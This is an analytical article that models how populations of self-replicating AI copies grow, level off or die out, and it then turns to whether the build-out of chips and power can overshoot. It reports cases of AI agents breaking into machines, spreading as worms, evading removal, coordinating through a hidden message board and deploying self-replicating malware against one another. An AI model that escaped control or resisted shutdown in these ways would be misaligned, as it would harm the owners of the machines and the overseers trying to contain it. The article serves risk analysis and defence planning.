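The time needed to transfer a copy limits how fast a population can double, however well it searches for new machines. The Slammer worm fitted into a single message of about 400 bytes. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as much. A server that sends one gigabit a second needs 16 minutes to transmit them, so a population that passes its weights from parent to child over such connections can't double in less time than that.

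In a minority of the successful runs reported by Air and colleagues, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from the parent. The new machine's download speed then matters more than the parent's upload speed. Spread by this route also depends on a website whose operators could remove the file or refuse the requests.

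A large population could also congest the network, as the Slammer worm did. Growing from 500,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a million would require transferring about 60 petabytes. At the 3.6-hour doubling time that Palisade's results imply for this model, the transfers would average about 37 terabits per second. Network operators would almost certainly notice that much traffic, and the slowest connections would fill up well before the machines ran out.

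If better security cut Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33 percent to 3.3 percent, the population would take almost nine times as long to fill a pool of any given size. Removing nine tenths of the machines from a pool of 10 million would shorten the filling time by 14 percent, if the remaining machines were just as easy to find. Lowering the success rate therefore gives defenders far more time to respond than shrinking a large pool, although a smaller pool limits the eventual damage.

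### When scarcity slows growth from the start

All of this treats machines as free until they run out. Copies that rent their machines face a different problem, since they have to pay from the first day. If each copy saves whatever it earns beyond its own rent and spends the savings on launching more copies, the population grows at this rate:

- Growth rate = (earnings per day − rent per day) ÷ cost of launching a copy

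At $1.50 an hour, the middle of Palisade's range, a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $36 a day. If a copy earns $50 a day, it has $14 left after rent. If launching another copy requires a week's rent in advance, or $252, the population would grow by 5.6 percent a day and double every 12.5 days, however quickly the copies can install themselves. Growing from one copy to a ceiling of 10 million would take about 290 days.

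Small changes in price have a large effect on growth because each copy's margin is thin. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. The same rise would increase the rent in the example to $46.80, leaving each copy only $3.20 a day to save and lengthening the doubling time from 12.5 days to 71. If the rent reached $50, growth would stop, perhaps with only a handful of copies running and millions of machines still in the world.

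So the objection that scarcity can slow growth from the start is correct for copies that rent. The reason is that they compete with everyone else who wants chips. The logistic equation can include these competitors by adding M, the number of places they already occupy:

- dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + M)/K)

If other users occupy 90 percent of the machines, even the first copy multiplies at only a tenth of r. The limit can therefore be very close even when machines far outnumber copies, because few of those machines may be free.

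Copies that break into machines avoid the rent but still face some of this competition. Code Red ran largely on office computers that people were using for other work, and it needed little of their capacity. A language model may need most of a chip's memory, which would make it harder to share a busy chip. How much this slows an unauthorised population depends on the share of chips that sit idle, which is unmeasured and also makes the ceiling so uncertain.

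Outside money lets the population grow without having to earn its costs, at least for a while. At $36 a day per copy, a backer with $1 million could pay for 10,000 copies for not quite three days, or 100 copies for about nine months. Funding 10,000 copies would let the population grow as fast as it could install itself, but the copies would have to earn enough to pay their own bills once the money ran out.

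## What would make a population of AI copies die out?

A shortage of machines normally makes a population of AI copies level off rather than die out. The population dies out only if it keeps losing copies faster than it adds them until none are left.

In their October 2026 model, Crawley and Tanaka work out when a population of AI copies would die out, and find that cooperation between copies can make the population's survival depend on its size.

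### Copies that work alone

In the simplest version, each copy tries on its own to add more. Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of copies that a success adds, and μ the loss rate over the time one attempt takes. In each such interval, the population changes by this fraction:

- Growth per interval = κq − μ

If each successful attempt adds one copy and the loss rate is 20 percent, the population grows only if more than 20 percent of attempts succeed. This threshold is the same for 16 copies as for 16,000.

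By this standard, some laboratory success rates are already high. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts in Palisade's tests. With a constant supply of targets that easy, the population would shrink only if it lost more than a third of its copies every 54 minutes. Cooperation matters most against harder targets, where a copy working alone usually fails.

### Copies that cooperate

In the second version, all N copies work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ copies for each existing member:

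- Growth per interval = κp(N) − μ

If larger groups of AI copies succeed more often, a group below a critical population size can shrink while a group of the same copies above that size grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In a weak Allee effect, larger groups also do better, but even a very small population can grow.

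To estimate how success rises with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth solves a constant share of the remaining unsolved cases, but multiplies the work required. They also assume that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give:

- p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

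Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a test group of N₀ copies. The collaboration gain, β, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Each doubling of the group multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β). Growth is zero when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives:

- Critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 copies succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 28.6 gives about 29, so the critical size is 16 × 29, or about 463. At this β, each doubling of the group reduces failures by only 2.4 percent, so it takes almost five doublings to bring the failure rate from 90 percent to 80.

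The critical size is very sensitive to these numbers because the exponent is so large.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 copies succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Loss rate a quarter higher, so 25% success needed | 2,900 |

A safety test with 16 copies could therefore show a shrinking population even though 500 copies of the same model would multiply. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how success changes. They also recommend re-estimating the critical size for every generation of models, since better models lower it.

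### What the model leaves out

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory that is not meant to make precise predictions. They assume an unlimited supply of machines, so a population above the critical size grows forever. They also assume that the same share of copies disappears at any population size, although a bigger population would probably attract more attention.

The main gap is data. For groups of agents doing security tasks, Crawley and Tanaka found published results for only 1, 4 and 16 agents, all from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the agents had to produce working attacks on known software flaws. Fitting the formula to these results gives collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, those gains give a critical size between 88 and about 1,800. Each fit uses only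 three data points, and none of the tasks involved adding new agents. Nobody has measured κ or μ for a real population either. OpenAI has run far more agents than these tests covered, with about 10,000 working at once on a mathematics problem.

It isn't clear how much cooperation helps. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents using the Mythos Preview model found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. But the separate agents could search only the core files of each project, and in those files the two methods found about as many flaws for the same effort. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that cooperation should matter more in real attacks, where agents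 can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond. That is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

Crawley and Tanaka also model less favourable kinds of cooperation. If coordination wastes some of the extra effort, the critical size in one example rises from 463 to 1,714. If a shared bottleneck limits how much useful work a group can do, a population that gains too little from collaboration shrinks at any size. If crowding reduces the group's total work, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

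Another assumption, that a joint success adds copies in proportion to the existing population, seems generous. It would make sense if each success opened a large pool of machines that every member could use. But breaking into a single server would add one copy whether the group had ten members or ten thousand. Larger groups would then gain less per member from each success, and cooperation could stop being worthwhile.

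The equation also describes an average, which can mislead when every copy depends on the same attempt. Suppose a success adds one copy per member and the loss rate is 20 percent. At the critical size, the population shrinks by 20 percent in four intervals out of five and grows by 80 percent in the other. The average change is zero, but five such intervals leave the population 26 percent smaller. To grow typically, and not just on average, it would need to succeed about 27.5 percent of the time, which takes about 7,700 copies instead of 463. The gap between the two sizes is much smaller when each success adds only a few percent to the population.

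### Adding a ceiling

Crawley and Tanaka note that κ should depend on population size if machines become scarce. The following extension, which is not part of their paper, multiplies additions by the share of machines still free, as the logistic equation does:

- Growth per interval = κp(N)(1 − N/K) − μ

K is the number of machines available to the population, free or occupied. The table uses the numbers from their example.

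| Machines (K) | Population dies out below | Population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 510 | 12,000 |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 15,000 | 640 | 3,100 |
| 12,000 | 750 | 2,000 |
| 11,000 | 840 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | Every size | – |

Halving the number of machines from 20,000 to 10,000 makes the population die out rather than shrink by half, because it needs at least about 10,300 machines to survive. With 10,000 machines, a population of about 1,100 has the best chance. Its joint attempts succeed 22.4 percent of the time, but 11 percent of the machines are already occupied, so the effective success rate is 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent it needs. Any other size does worse, because a larger population succeeds more often but leaves fewer machines free.

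Copies that work alone have no such tipping point. Their population settles at K × (1 − μ/κq), so halving the number of machines halves the population.

Extinction can be slow. Suppose a success adds one copy per member, the loss rate is 20 percent, and K drops suddenly from 20,000 to 10,000. The population falls from 4,800 to 2,000 in about 40 intervals. It later takes about 560 intervals to shrink from 1,500 to 800, because additions almost keep up with losses in that range. An observer could easily mistake this for a plateau. The population dies out after about 900 intervals in total, or about 170 if K drops to 5,000 instead.

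Yeast in the laboratory shows a similar pattern. Cells growing on sucrose release an enzyme that turns it into sugars they can absorb, and most of the benefit goes to their neighbours. According to *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, the population shrinks at both low and high densities and grows fastest in between, as in the extended model. *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation* describes a sudden collapse when too few enzyme producers remain. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, note that researchers have measured few Allee effects in nature. There are no such measurements for AI populations.

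### Patched weaknesses and withdrawn access

Owners reduce the number of machines open to intrusion by fixing weaknesses, and copies increase it by finding new ones. Suppose each weakness opens 10,000 machines, the copies find a new weakness every 25 days, and owners take an average of 50 days to fix it and remove any copy. Two weaknesses are then open on average, so the ceiling is 20,000 machines. If owners took 25 days, the ceiling would be 10,000, too low for the cooperating population in the table. As that population shrank, it would probably also find new weaknesses more slowly, which would lower the ceiling further.

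Old worms show that owners can be slow to patch, but unlike AI agents, those worms couldn't look for new weaknesses. Anthropic's 45 agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of running out. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that the Toronto worm read public security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training ended. But defenders have the same tools, and Anthropic uses AI agents to find flaws in open-source software so that they can be fixed. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will be faster over several years.

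Withdrawing access raises the loss rate. Owners can disconnect machines, cloud companies can close accounts, and administrators can cancel stolen passwords. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that these measures, along with patching and dividing networks into separate parts, still interrupt the spread of an AI worm.

Removing copies at a steady rate may shrink a population without eliminating it. *AgentWorm* (2026) studies harmful instructions that spread between existing AI agents, and assumes that people clean up 5 percent of the infected agents in each round of contact. Cleaned agents can be infected again, so the projected number of infections levels off above zero. For independent copies that succeed 30 percent of the time, with κ equal to 1, a loss rate of 20 percent leaves a third of the machines occupied, and a rate of 25 percent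 leaves a sixth. The population disappears only when the loss rate reaches 30 percent.

A cooperating population is more fragile. With 20,000 machines, an 8 percent rise in the loss rate, from 20 to 21.6 percent, would wipe it out. Higher losses can also create a critical size, below which a population shrinks, where none existed. In a model of two microbes that feed each other, *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* finds that washing cells out of the vessel faster turns a weak Allee effect, in which small populations grow slowly, into a strong one, which has a critical size.

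Removing the copies is hard to coordinate in practice. Air and colleagues warn that there is no single off switch for copies running on many owners' machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that no organisation has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. It suggests that organisations limit how many agents they run and how much those agents spend, but such limits apply only to agents they still control.

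### Lost income

Copies that rent their machines also need money, which they hold as a stock of savings and replenish with a flow of earnings. If earnings stop, the copies survive until their savings run out. Copies with similar savings would then disappear at about the same time, after a period in which the population looked healthy.

The Spore.fun project came close to testing this. In December 2024, it launched an AI agent that had to pay for its own computing by issuing a cryptocurrency token and promoting it on social media. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the agent and its descendants for several months. An agent could reproduce if its token reached a market value of $500,000. Under the rules, an agent that failed to reach this value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

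The original agent had two offspring. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, while the original agent still had about $114,000.

Several pressures acted at once. Automated traders bought up new tokens immediately, which drove away other buyers, and the developers had to redesign the launch process to protect later generations. The social media site limited how often agents could post and had the power to suspend their accounts. Speculators' enthusiasm affected an agent's chances more than any feature of its design did. Hu and Rong can't separate these causes, and the self-destruction rule makes the experiment harsher than ordinary business. Still, the experiment shows how a population can fail when all its members depend on the same source of income.

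There is little evidence that agents can earn a steady income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, while renting a machine to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects. Newer models are much more capable, and falling computing costs also help, but Qu and colleagues note that existing tests rarely measure income and costs together.

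Smaller trials have had similar results. *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped on build or die, a website where agents must support themselves. Some stopped because their users shut them down and others because their deposits ran out. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, two agents earned nothing on a simulated internet, but both suspected it was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret.

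### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one model share its flaws, so a single event can remove many of them at once. After the event, the normal loss rate applies again. With 20,000 machines, the cooperating population of 4,800 in the table recovers if at least 570 copies remain, so the event would have to remove about 88 percent of them to prevent recovery. With 12,000 machines, removing 63 percent is enough. Having fewer machines therefore makes the population smaller and easier to destroy in a single event.

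Such agents can behave very similarly, as Anthropic found in its experiments. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name. Agents sharing a queue for computing jobs flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents outside these experiments to vary more because their circumstances differ, but still less than people do.

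Using several models would offer some protection, but perhaps less than it seems. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports increasing evidence that different models share weaknesses. Developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods, and often train small models to imitate larger ones.

No shared flaw has yet wiped out a population of AI copies. The nearest precedent is the computer worm Code Red, whose copies all stopped spreading at a time set in their code.

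### Copies that fight each other

Copies might also shut one another down. Anthropic tested this by giving three agents, all running the same Claude model, incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model and let the agents work for four hours.

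The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept stopping rival programs, and disguised harmful code, some of it self-replicating, as another agent's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Agents using the newer Mythos 5 agreed to a truce in 98 percent of runs, but the most advanced models often locked out their rivals first, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*.

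Fighting between copies raises losses most when the population is large, because copies then meet more often. Among independent copies, fighting would make the population settle at a lower level, but it would ease off as numbers fell, so it is unlikely to kill the last copies. A cooperating population could die out, because fighting removes members and presumably makes the rest less willing to work together.

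The experiment is limited evidence for either outcome. The researchers gave the agents conflicting goals, and the losers were locked out of a shared machine but not deleted. Copies with the same goal would have less reason to fight. The truces also suggest that conflict may become less common as models improve, though Anthropic warns that more capable models don't automatically cooperate better.

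Defenders could deliberately create competition for computing resources. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses a 2025 proposal by Vermeer to release harmless "digital vermin" that would occupy these resources before rogue AI could use them. This would reduce the number of AI copies that could run, without removing any machines. Vermeer doubted that the vermin would compete effectively, and they would also take resources from the machines' owners.

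### Errors that build up

A population of AI copies can die out with no shortage of machines if each copy sets up the next slightly worse than its own parent did, so that the number of new copies each one makes falls with every generation. Suppose the first copy makes three more, and each later generation makes 20 percent fewer per copy than the one before. If each generation stops once the next is running, the generations contain 1, 3, 7, 14, 21, 26 and 26 copies, then 20, 13, 6 and 3 before the population dies out.

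A correctly copied file of weights is identical to the original, so copying doesn't degrade the model, but errors can build up in the notes, settings and instructions that pass from one copy to the next. Qu and colleagues describe how agents that rely on their own earlier output can turn a small early mistake into a failed project. Spore.fun's agents stored every message they received, and hostile users found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it often enough.

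The evidence against steady decline is at least as strong as the evidence for it. In Anthropic's tests on household devices, small models became better at setting up later generations when they inherited notes. Faulty copies also reproduce less, which helps to remove their errors from the population. The population can restart from a clean version if early copies keep running or new ones download the original weights and instructions. In the Toronto experiments, the longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, which is too few to reveal a slow decline.

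Agents may also fail because they neglect to keep themselves running. Fortune (2026) reports that a simulated society of GPT-5-mini agents lasted seven days because the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival, while a society of Gemini agents ran for 15. One run with a small model is weak evidence about stronger models.

### Why late detection makes the fall sharper

Suppose a population of AI copies would double every two days if none were removed, but defenders remove each copy a fixed time after it starts. If that time is less than 2.9 days (1.44 doubling times), the average copy makes less than one replacement and the population dies out. If it is longer, the population grows. The table shows the growth over 30 days and what happens if a patch then prevents all new copies.

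| Copies removed after | Growth in 30 days | Half gone after the patch | All gone after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 180-fold | 2.3 days | 4 days |
| 6 days | 4,900-fold | 4.1 days | 6 days |
| 10 days | 23,000-fold | 8 days | 10 days |

Late detection allows a much higher peak because every copy has longer to make others. It also concentrates the losses near the end of the decline, because most copies in a fast-growing population are new and defenders find the newest ones last. With a ten-day delay, only about 16 percent of the copies disappear in the first five days after the patch, and half disappear in the last two days. The higher peak also makes the number lost per day far larger.

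These figures assume that there are always enough machines. They also assume that the delay stays constant, although a population 23,000 times larger would be much harder to overlook. A large outbreak might prompt many owners to act together, which would make the fall even sharper.

### Survivors and regrowth

Independent copies can recover from very few survivors. If each copy adds new ones at a rate of 10 percent a day and has a 3 percent daily chance of being removed, a single survivor's line has a 30 percent chance of eventually dying out. For n survivors, the chance that every line dies out is 0.3ⁿ, which is less than 1 percent for four survivors. Removing 99 percent of a population of 4,800 would leave 48 copies, which would return to near the old size after about seven doublings unless the removals had also closed the weaknesses or permanently raised the loss rate.

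Cooperating copies have more trouble recovering if their numbers fall below the critical size. Pest control relies on the same principle. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* cites work suggesting that an invading species will die out once control measures push its density below the Allee threshold. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* reports that the yeast populations in its experiments also need a minimum starting size to survive repeated dilution.

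Surviving AI copies may have an advantage over surviving yeast, because they could keep what the larger population learned. Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives 300 survivors the same chance of success as a new population of 300. If the survivors still have a list of open machines or a record of methods that worked, their critical size could be much lower. They might also switch to a better model. Saved weights can also outlast every running copy, so a population may restart after falling to zero.

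Some survivors may be harder to remove than the population they came from. Anderson argues that any process that removes groups of agents favours the most persistent ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI had earlier cleared the board without noticing what it was, but the agents eventually set it up again. Clearing one channel didn't stop them, but this doesn't show selection for persistence, because nobody compared persistent agents with others.

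*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington in which players carried out an international shutdown of a rogue AI. This took them a few months, and by then a highly capable system was hiding on a few computers. Afterwards, the players largely agreed that the AI would win. The exercise shows only what its participants think is plausible, but a few surviving copies could be enough to regrow the population, which supports their concern about delay.

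Proving that no copies remain may be harder than removing most of them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that surviving systems would probably stay hidden while networks were disconnected, which would tempt people to reconnect the networks. Replacing the network and computing equipment would make it almost certain that no copies remained, but would be enormously expensive. Otherwise, defenders would have to keep the loss rate high long after the last visible copy disappeared.

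## Can the build-out of chips and power overshoot?

Unauthorised copies can only run on machines that already exist, but companies can build more. Chip production, electric power and money all limit how fast they can build. Chips and power don't run out the way ore does in World3, so a shortage of either would normally slow the build-out without reversing it. Money is more likely to cause a bust, because companies have to spend it years before they know how much computing their customers will want.

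### Why chips and power differ from ore

A tonne of ore is gone once World3's factories have used it, and the next tonne costs more to extract. A chip can repeat the same calculation for years. It leaves service because it wears out or because newer chips do the work more cheaply, so the number in use depends on production and lifetime:

- Yearly change in chips in use = chips produced per year − chips in use ÷ average lifetime

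If factories make 10 million chips a year and each lasts five years, the number in use rises to 50 million and stays there. A limit on production therefore leads to a plateau. Even if production halved, the number would fall gradually to 25 million as older chips wore out.

Electric power is a flow, so using it this year leaves no less for next year. If a company buys twice as many chips as its power supply can run, half of them sit in a warehouse, but the rest work as well as before. Some of the electricity comes from burning gas, which is a stock, but data centres use far too little gas to exhaust the world's supply soon.

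The build-out could still lower the limit on its own growth by provoking opposition. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported in 2025 that several jurisdictions had halted new data centres while grid operators worked through a backlog of connection requests. Governments can lift such bans, so the limit could rise again, much as overgrazed grass can grow back.

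### How fast the build-out is growing

Computing capacity is growing much faster than the electricity supply. Epoch AI finds that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and that the capacity added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even if additions keep growing at this pace, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because a total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it.

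The electricity and spending figures in the table come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and the figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power | Threefold in 2025 | 8 months |
| New computing power added per quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 9 months |
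| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 | 10 months |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies | 75% expected in 2026 | 15 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% in 2025 | 21 months |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% in 2025 | 4.4 years |

The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Use by AI-focused centres would triple, or grow by about 25 percent a year, half the rate of 2025. Despite booming investment, the IEA considers much faster growth before 2030 less likely than it did a year earlier, because equipment shortages have worsened.

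*Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists grid connections, new transmission lines, gas turbines, transformers, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a timeline that extends to six years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the IEA's findings, gives waits of two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. It also reports that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. Waits for grid connections vary by region, and some companies try to avoid them by generating their own power. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 are under construction.

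### System dynamics models of AI

Several research groups have recently applied World3's method to AI. Their models are useful for studying shortages and pollution, but they leave out most of what could cause an investment bust.

In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) diagram feedback loops but do not simulate them. In their diagrams, better models attract capital, which pays for more chips and larger models. They identify six barriers to this growth: diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of training data, poor returns for investors, a shortage of energy, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. They treat only performance, data and energy as limits the industry already responds to. They wrote in January 2025 that capital was "not yet scarce".

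They also describe how AI could overshoot, by adding an arrow from the industry's activity to its surroundings' capacity to support it. If growth damages that capacity, collapse becomes possible. As in the small models of growth, the outcome depends on how large the damage is, how quickly the capacity recovers and how late the response comes, none of which can be determined from diagrams without numbers.

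*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) reports a simulation that adds AI to the standard run of the 2004 version of World3 as a third source of lasting pollution, alongside industry and farming. The model calculates AI's pollution by multiplying the share of industrial output spent on AI by the carbon emissions and electronic waste per unit of spending. Emissions and waste per unit fall over time as technology improves, but only to a minimum.

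Adding AI to the model makes pollution peak later and 4 percent higher, then decline more slowly, leaving 45 percent more in 2100. The study doesn't show whether AI itself would overshoot, because the AI in this model uses no extra ore, has no capital stock of its own and makes no one more productive. The researchers first tried to build a separate AI sector, but it needed more data than they had. They also left the ore part of the model unchanged, although ore depletion is what ends growth in the standard run. They call the work a proof of concept and warn that their pollution estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

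The most detailed simulation of the build-out itself is by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding the Machine*, who work at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company. It covers 1980 to 2060, with separate data centres for AI and general computing and four generations of chips. Demand depends on how many people are online, what computing costs and how much they will pay for it. Companies then build as much of what they want as supplies allow:

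- Share of planned data centres built = the smaller of (available power ÷ power needed) and (available chips ÷ chips needed)

Under this equation, a power shortage slows construction. If only half the necessary power is available, companies build half as many new centres, but the old ones keep running. In the main run, data centres' energy use more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, with no crash. That growth averages only about 4 percent a year, but if the IEA is right, the first doubling will take five years.

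The main run allows up to 15 gigawatts of new power supply a year, and the grid never limits construction. In runs with half or a quarter as much power available, power became a constraint in the 2030s and AI expanded less, while general computing was unaffected. Real limits may come sooner. The IEA's projection to 2030 implies that demand will grow by an average of 10.6 gigawatts a year, and the grid would need more capacity than that to cover peaks. If the 15 gigawatts are meant for the whole world, they leave little to spare.

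One of the model's nine feedback loops could contribute to a bust. When there is too much computing for sale, profits shrink, companies cut costs, and service gets worse. Customers then pay less, which leaves even more computing unsold. But demand stays ahead of capacity in the main run, so this loop never starts. The model also has no debt and no investors whose expectations could change.

En-ROADS, a climate simulator that the non-profit Climate Interactive developed with MIT Sloan, has included data centres since July 2026. As Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS* explains, it calculates their electricity use by multiplying four quantities:

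- Electricity use = population × economic output per person × computing per unit of output × electricity per unit of computing

In the model, computing becomes cheaper and more useful with experience, which encourages more use, but the modellers assume that growth in computing per unit of output eventually levels off. Electricity use rises from about 810 terawatt-hours in 2026 to nearly 6,500 in 2100, an average of 2.8 percent a year. The starting figure is well above the IEA's 485 for 2025. The smooth rise is weak evidence against a bust, because the modellers assume steady economic growth and include no way for companies to overbuild.

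### How long would energy last at 15 percent growth?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider a longer-term limit, the Earth's energy resources. They suggest that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year, and calculate how soon this would exhaust those resources. Their main results come from simple algebra, supported by a system dynamics simulation.

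Suppose the world uses an amount C of a resource this year, and use grows at rate g. Total use over T years is C(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to the available stock, R, gives the time until it runs out:

- T = (1/g) ln(1 + gR/C)

R/C is the number of years the stock would last at the present rate of use. The earlier calculation for World3's ore used the same formula.

| Stock, in years of present use | Lasts at 3% growth | Lasts at 15% growth |
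|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 114 years | 33 years |
| 1 million | 344 years | 79 years |
| 1 billion | 574 years | 126 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith are right that exponential growth would exhaust even enormous stocks surprisingly soon. But the time to depletion is only roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, not exactly so as they write. Growing five times as fast always shortens the time by less than a factor of five (3.4 in the top row and 4.6 in the bottom row). Faster growth due to AI therefore can't turn thousands of years into decades, though they suggest it could. Most of that difference comes from assuming that use grows at all, rather than staying constant.

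Sunlight is a flow, so growth would not deplete it, but growth would have to stop once use matched the rate at which usable sunlight arrives. If the usable supply were 1,000 times present use, use would reach that limit in 230 years at 3 percent annual growth and in 46 years at 15 percent. What happened next would depend on delays and debts, as with any other limit.

Electricity use can grow by 15 percent a year for a while, since China's grew about that fast in several years of the 2000s. But data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, so their 17 percent growth added about a quarter of a percentage point to world growth. To raise world growth from 3 to 15 percent, they would have to add about 3,900 terawatt-hours in a single year, eight times what they used in 2025. The IEA also expects the extra economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only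 1 to 4 percent by 2035.

Sustaining such growth for decades is even harder. After the 33 years in the table, the world would use 151 times as much energy per year as at the start. AI-run factories that built their own power plants might make that conceivable, but ordinary demand for computing almost certainly wouldn't.

Past forecasts are another reason for doubt. Özgün and colleagues cite a 1999 Forbes article that predicted computers and the internet would use nearly half of US electricity within a decade. By the mid-2000s, they used a few percent. Data centres' worldwide electricity use doubled from 2000 to 2005, rose by 56 percent in the next five years, and then hardly grew for some time because equipment became more efficient. Rapid growth has recently returned, so such a lull can end, but this history also shows that the growth rate in a few boom years is a poor guide to the next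 thirty years.

### How investment can overshoot

A shortage can lead to a glut if companies respond by ordering too much. Suppose new data centres take two years to build, and companies order enough to meet demand at its current growth rate. If demand then grows more slowly, they will have more data centres than they need.

| Growth companies plan for | Actual growth in demand | Capacity after two years, compared with demand |
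|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 1.6 times |
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 2.8 times |
| 2.5-fold a year | None | 6.3 times |
| 50% a year | 25% a year | 1.4 times |
| 50% a year | None | 2.3 times |

Demand doesn't fall in any of these cases. In the second, it still grows by 50 percent a year, yet companies have enough spare capacity to stop building for two and a half years. They could limit the surplus by cancelling orders, and shortages of power or memory might prevent some of it from being built.

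Longer waits for equipment make forecasting mistakes more expensive. Suppose an electricity company ordered turbines in 2025, expecting electricity use by AI-focused data centres to keep growing by 50 percent a year. It would plan for them to use 7.6 times as much after five years. If their use only triples, as the IEA projects, the company would have planned for two and a half times as much as they needed. Manufacturers' reluctance to expand slows the build-out now, but it makes a glut less likely.

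Companies that sell chips face a further risk, because their sales depend mainly on how fast the number of chips is growing. Suppose data centres go from 10 to 30 million chips in a year and also replace 2 million old ones, so they buy 22 million. If they then keep 30 million chips and replace a fifth of them each year, they buy only 6 million. Chip sales fall by 73 percent, even though the number of chips in use stays the same.

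Debt makes a slowdown harder to survive, because borrowers owe the same payments even if their income falls. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and would exceed $700 billion in 2026 if it grew by 75 percent. Five companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. The agency concludes that data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own resources, and that its growth will depend on market sentiment.

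Long contracts are another commitment that is hard to reverse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites reports that OpenAI mostly rents its computing power on long-term contracts. These protect the owners of the machines from a brief fall in demand if the customer can still pay.

### The telecoms bust

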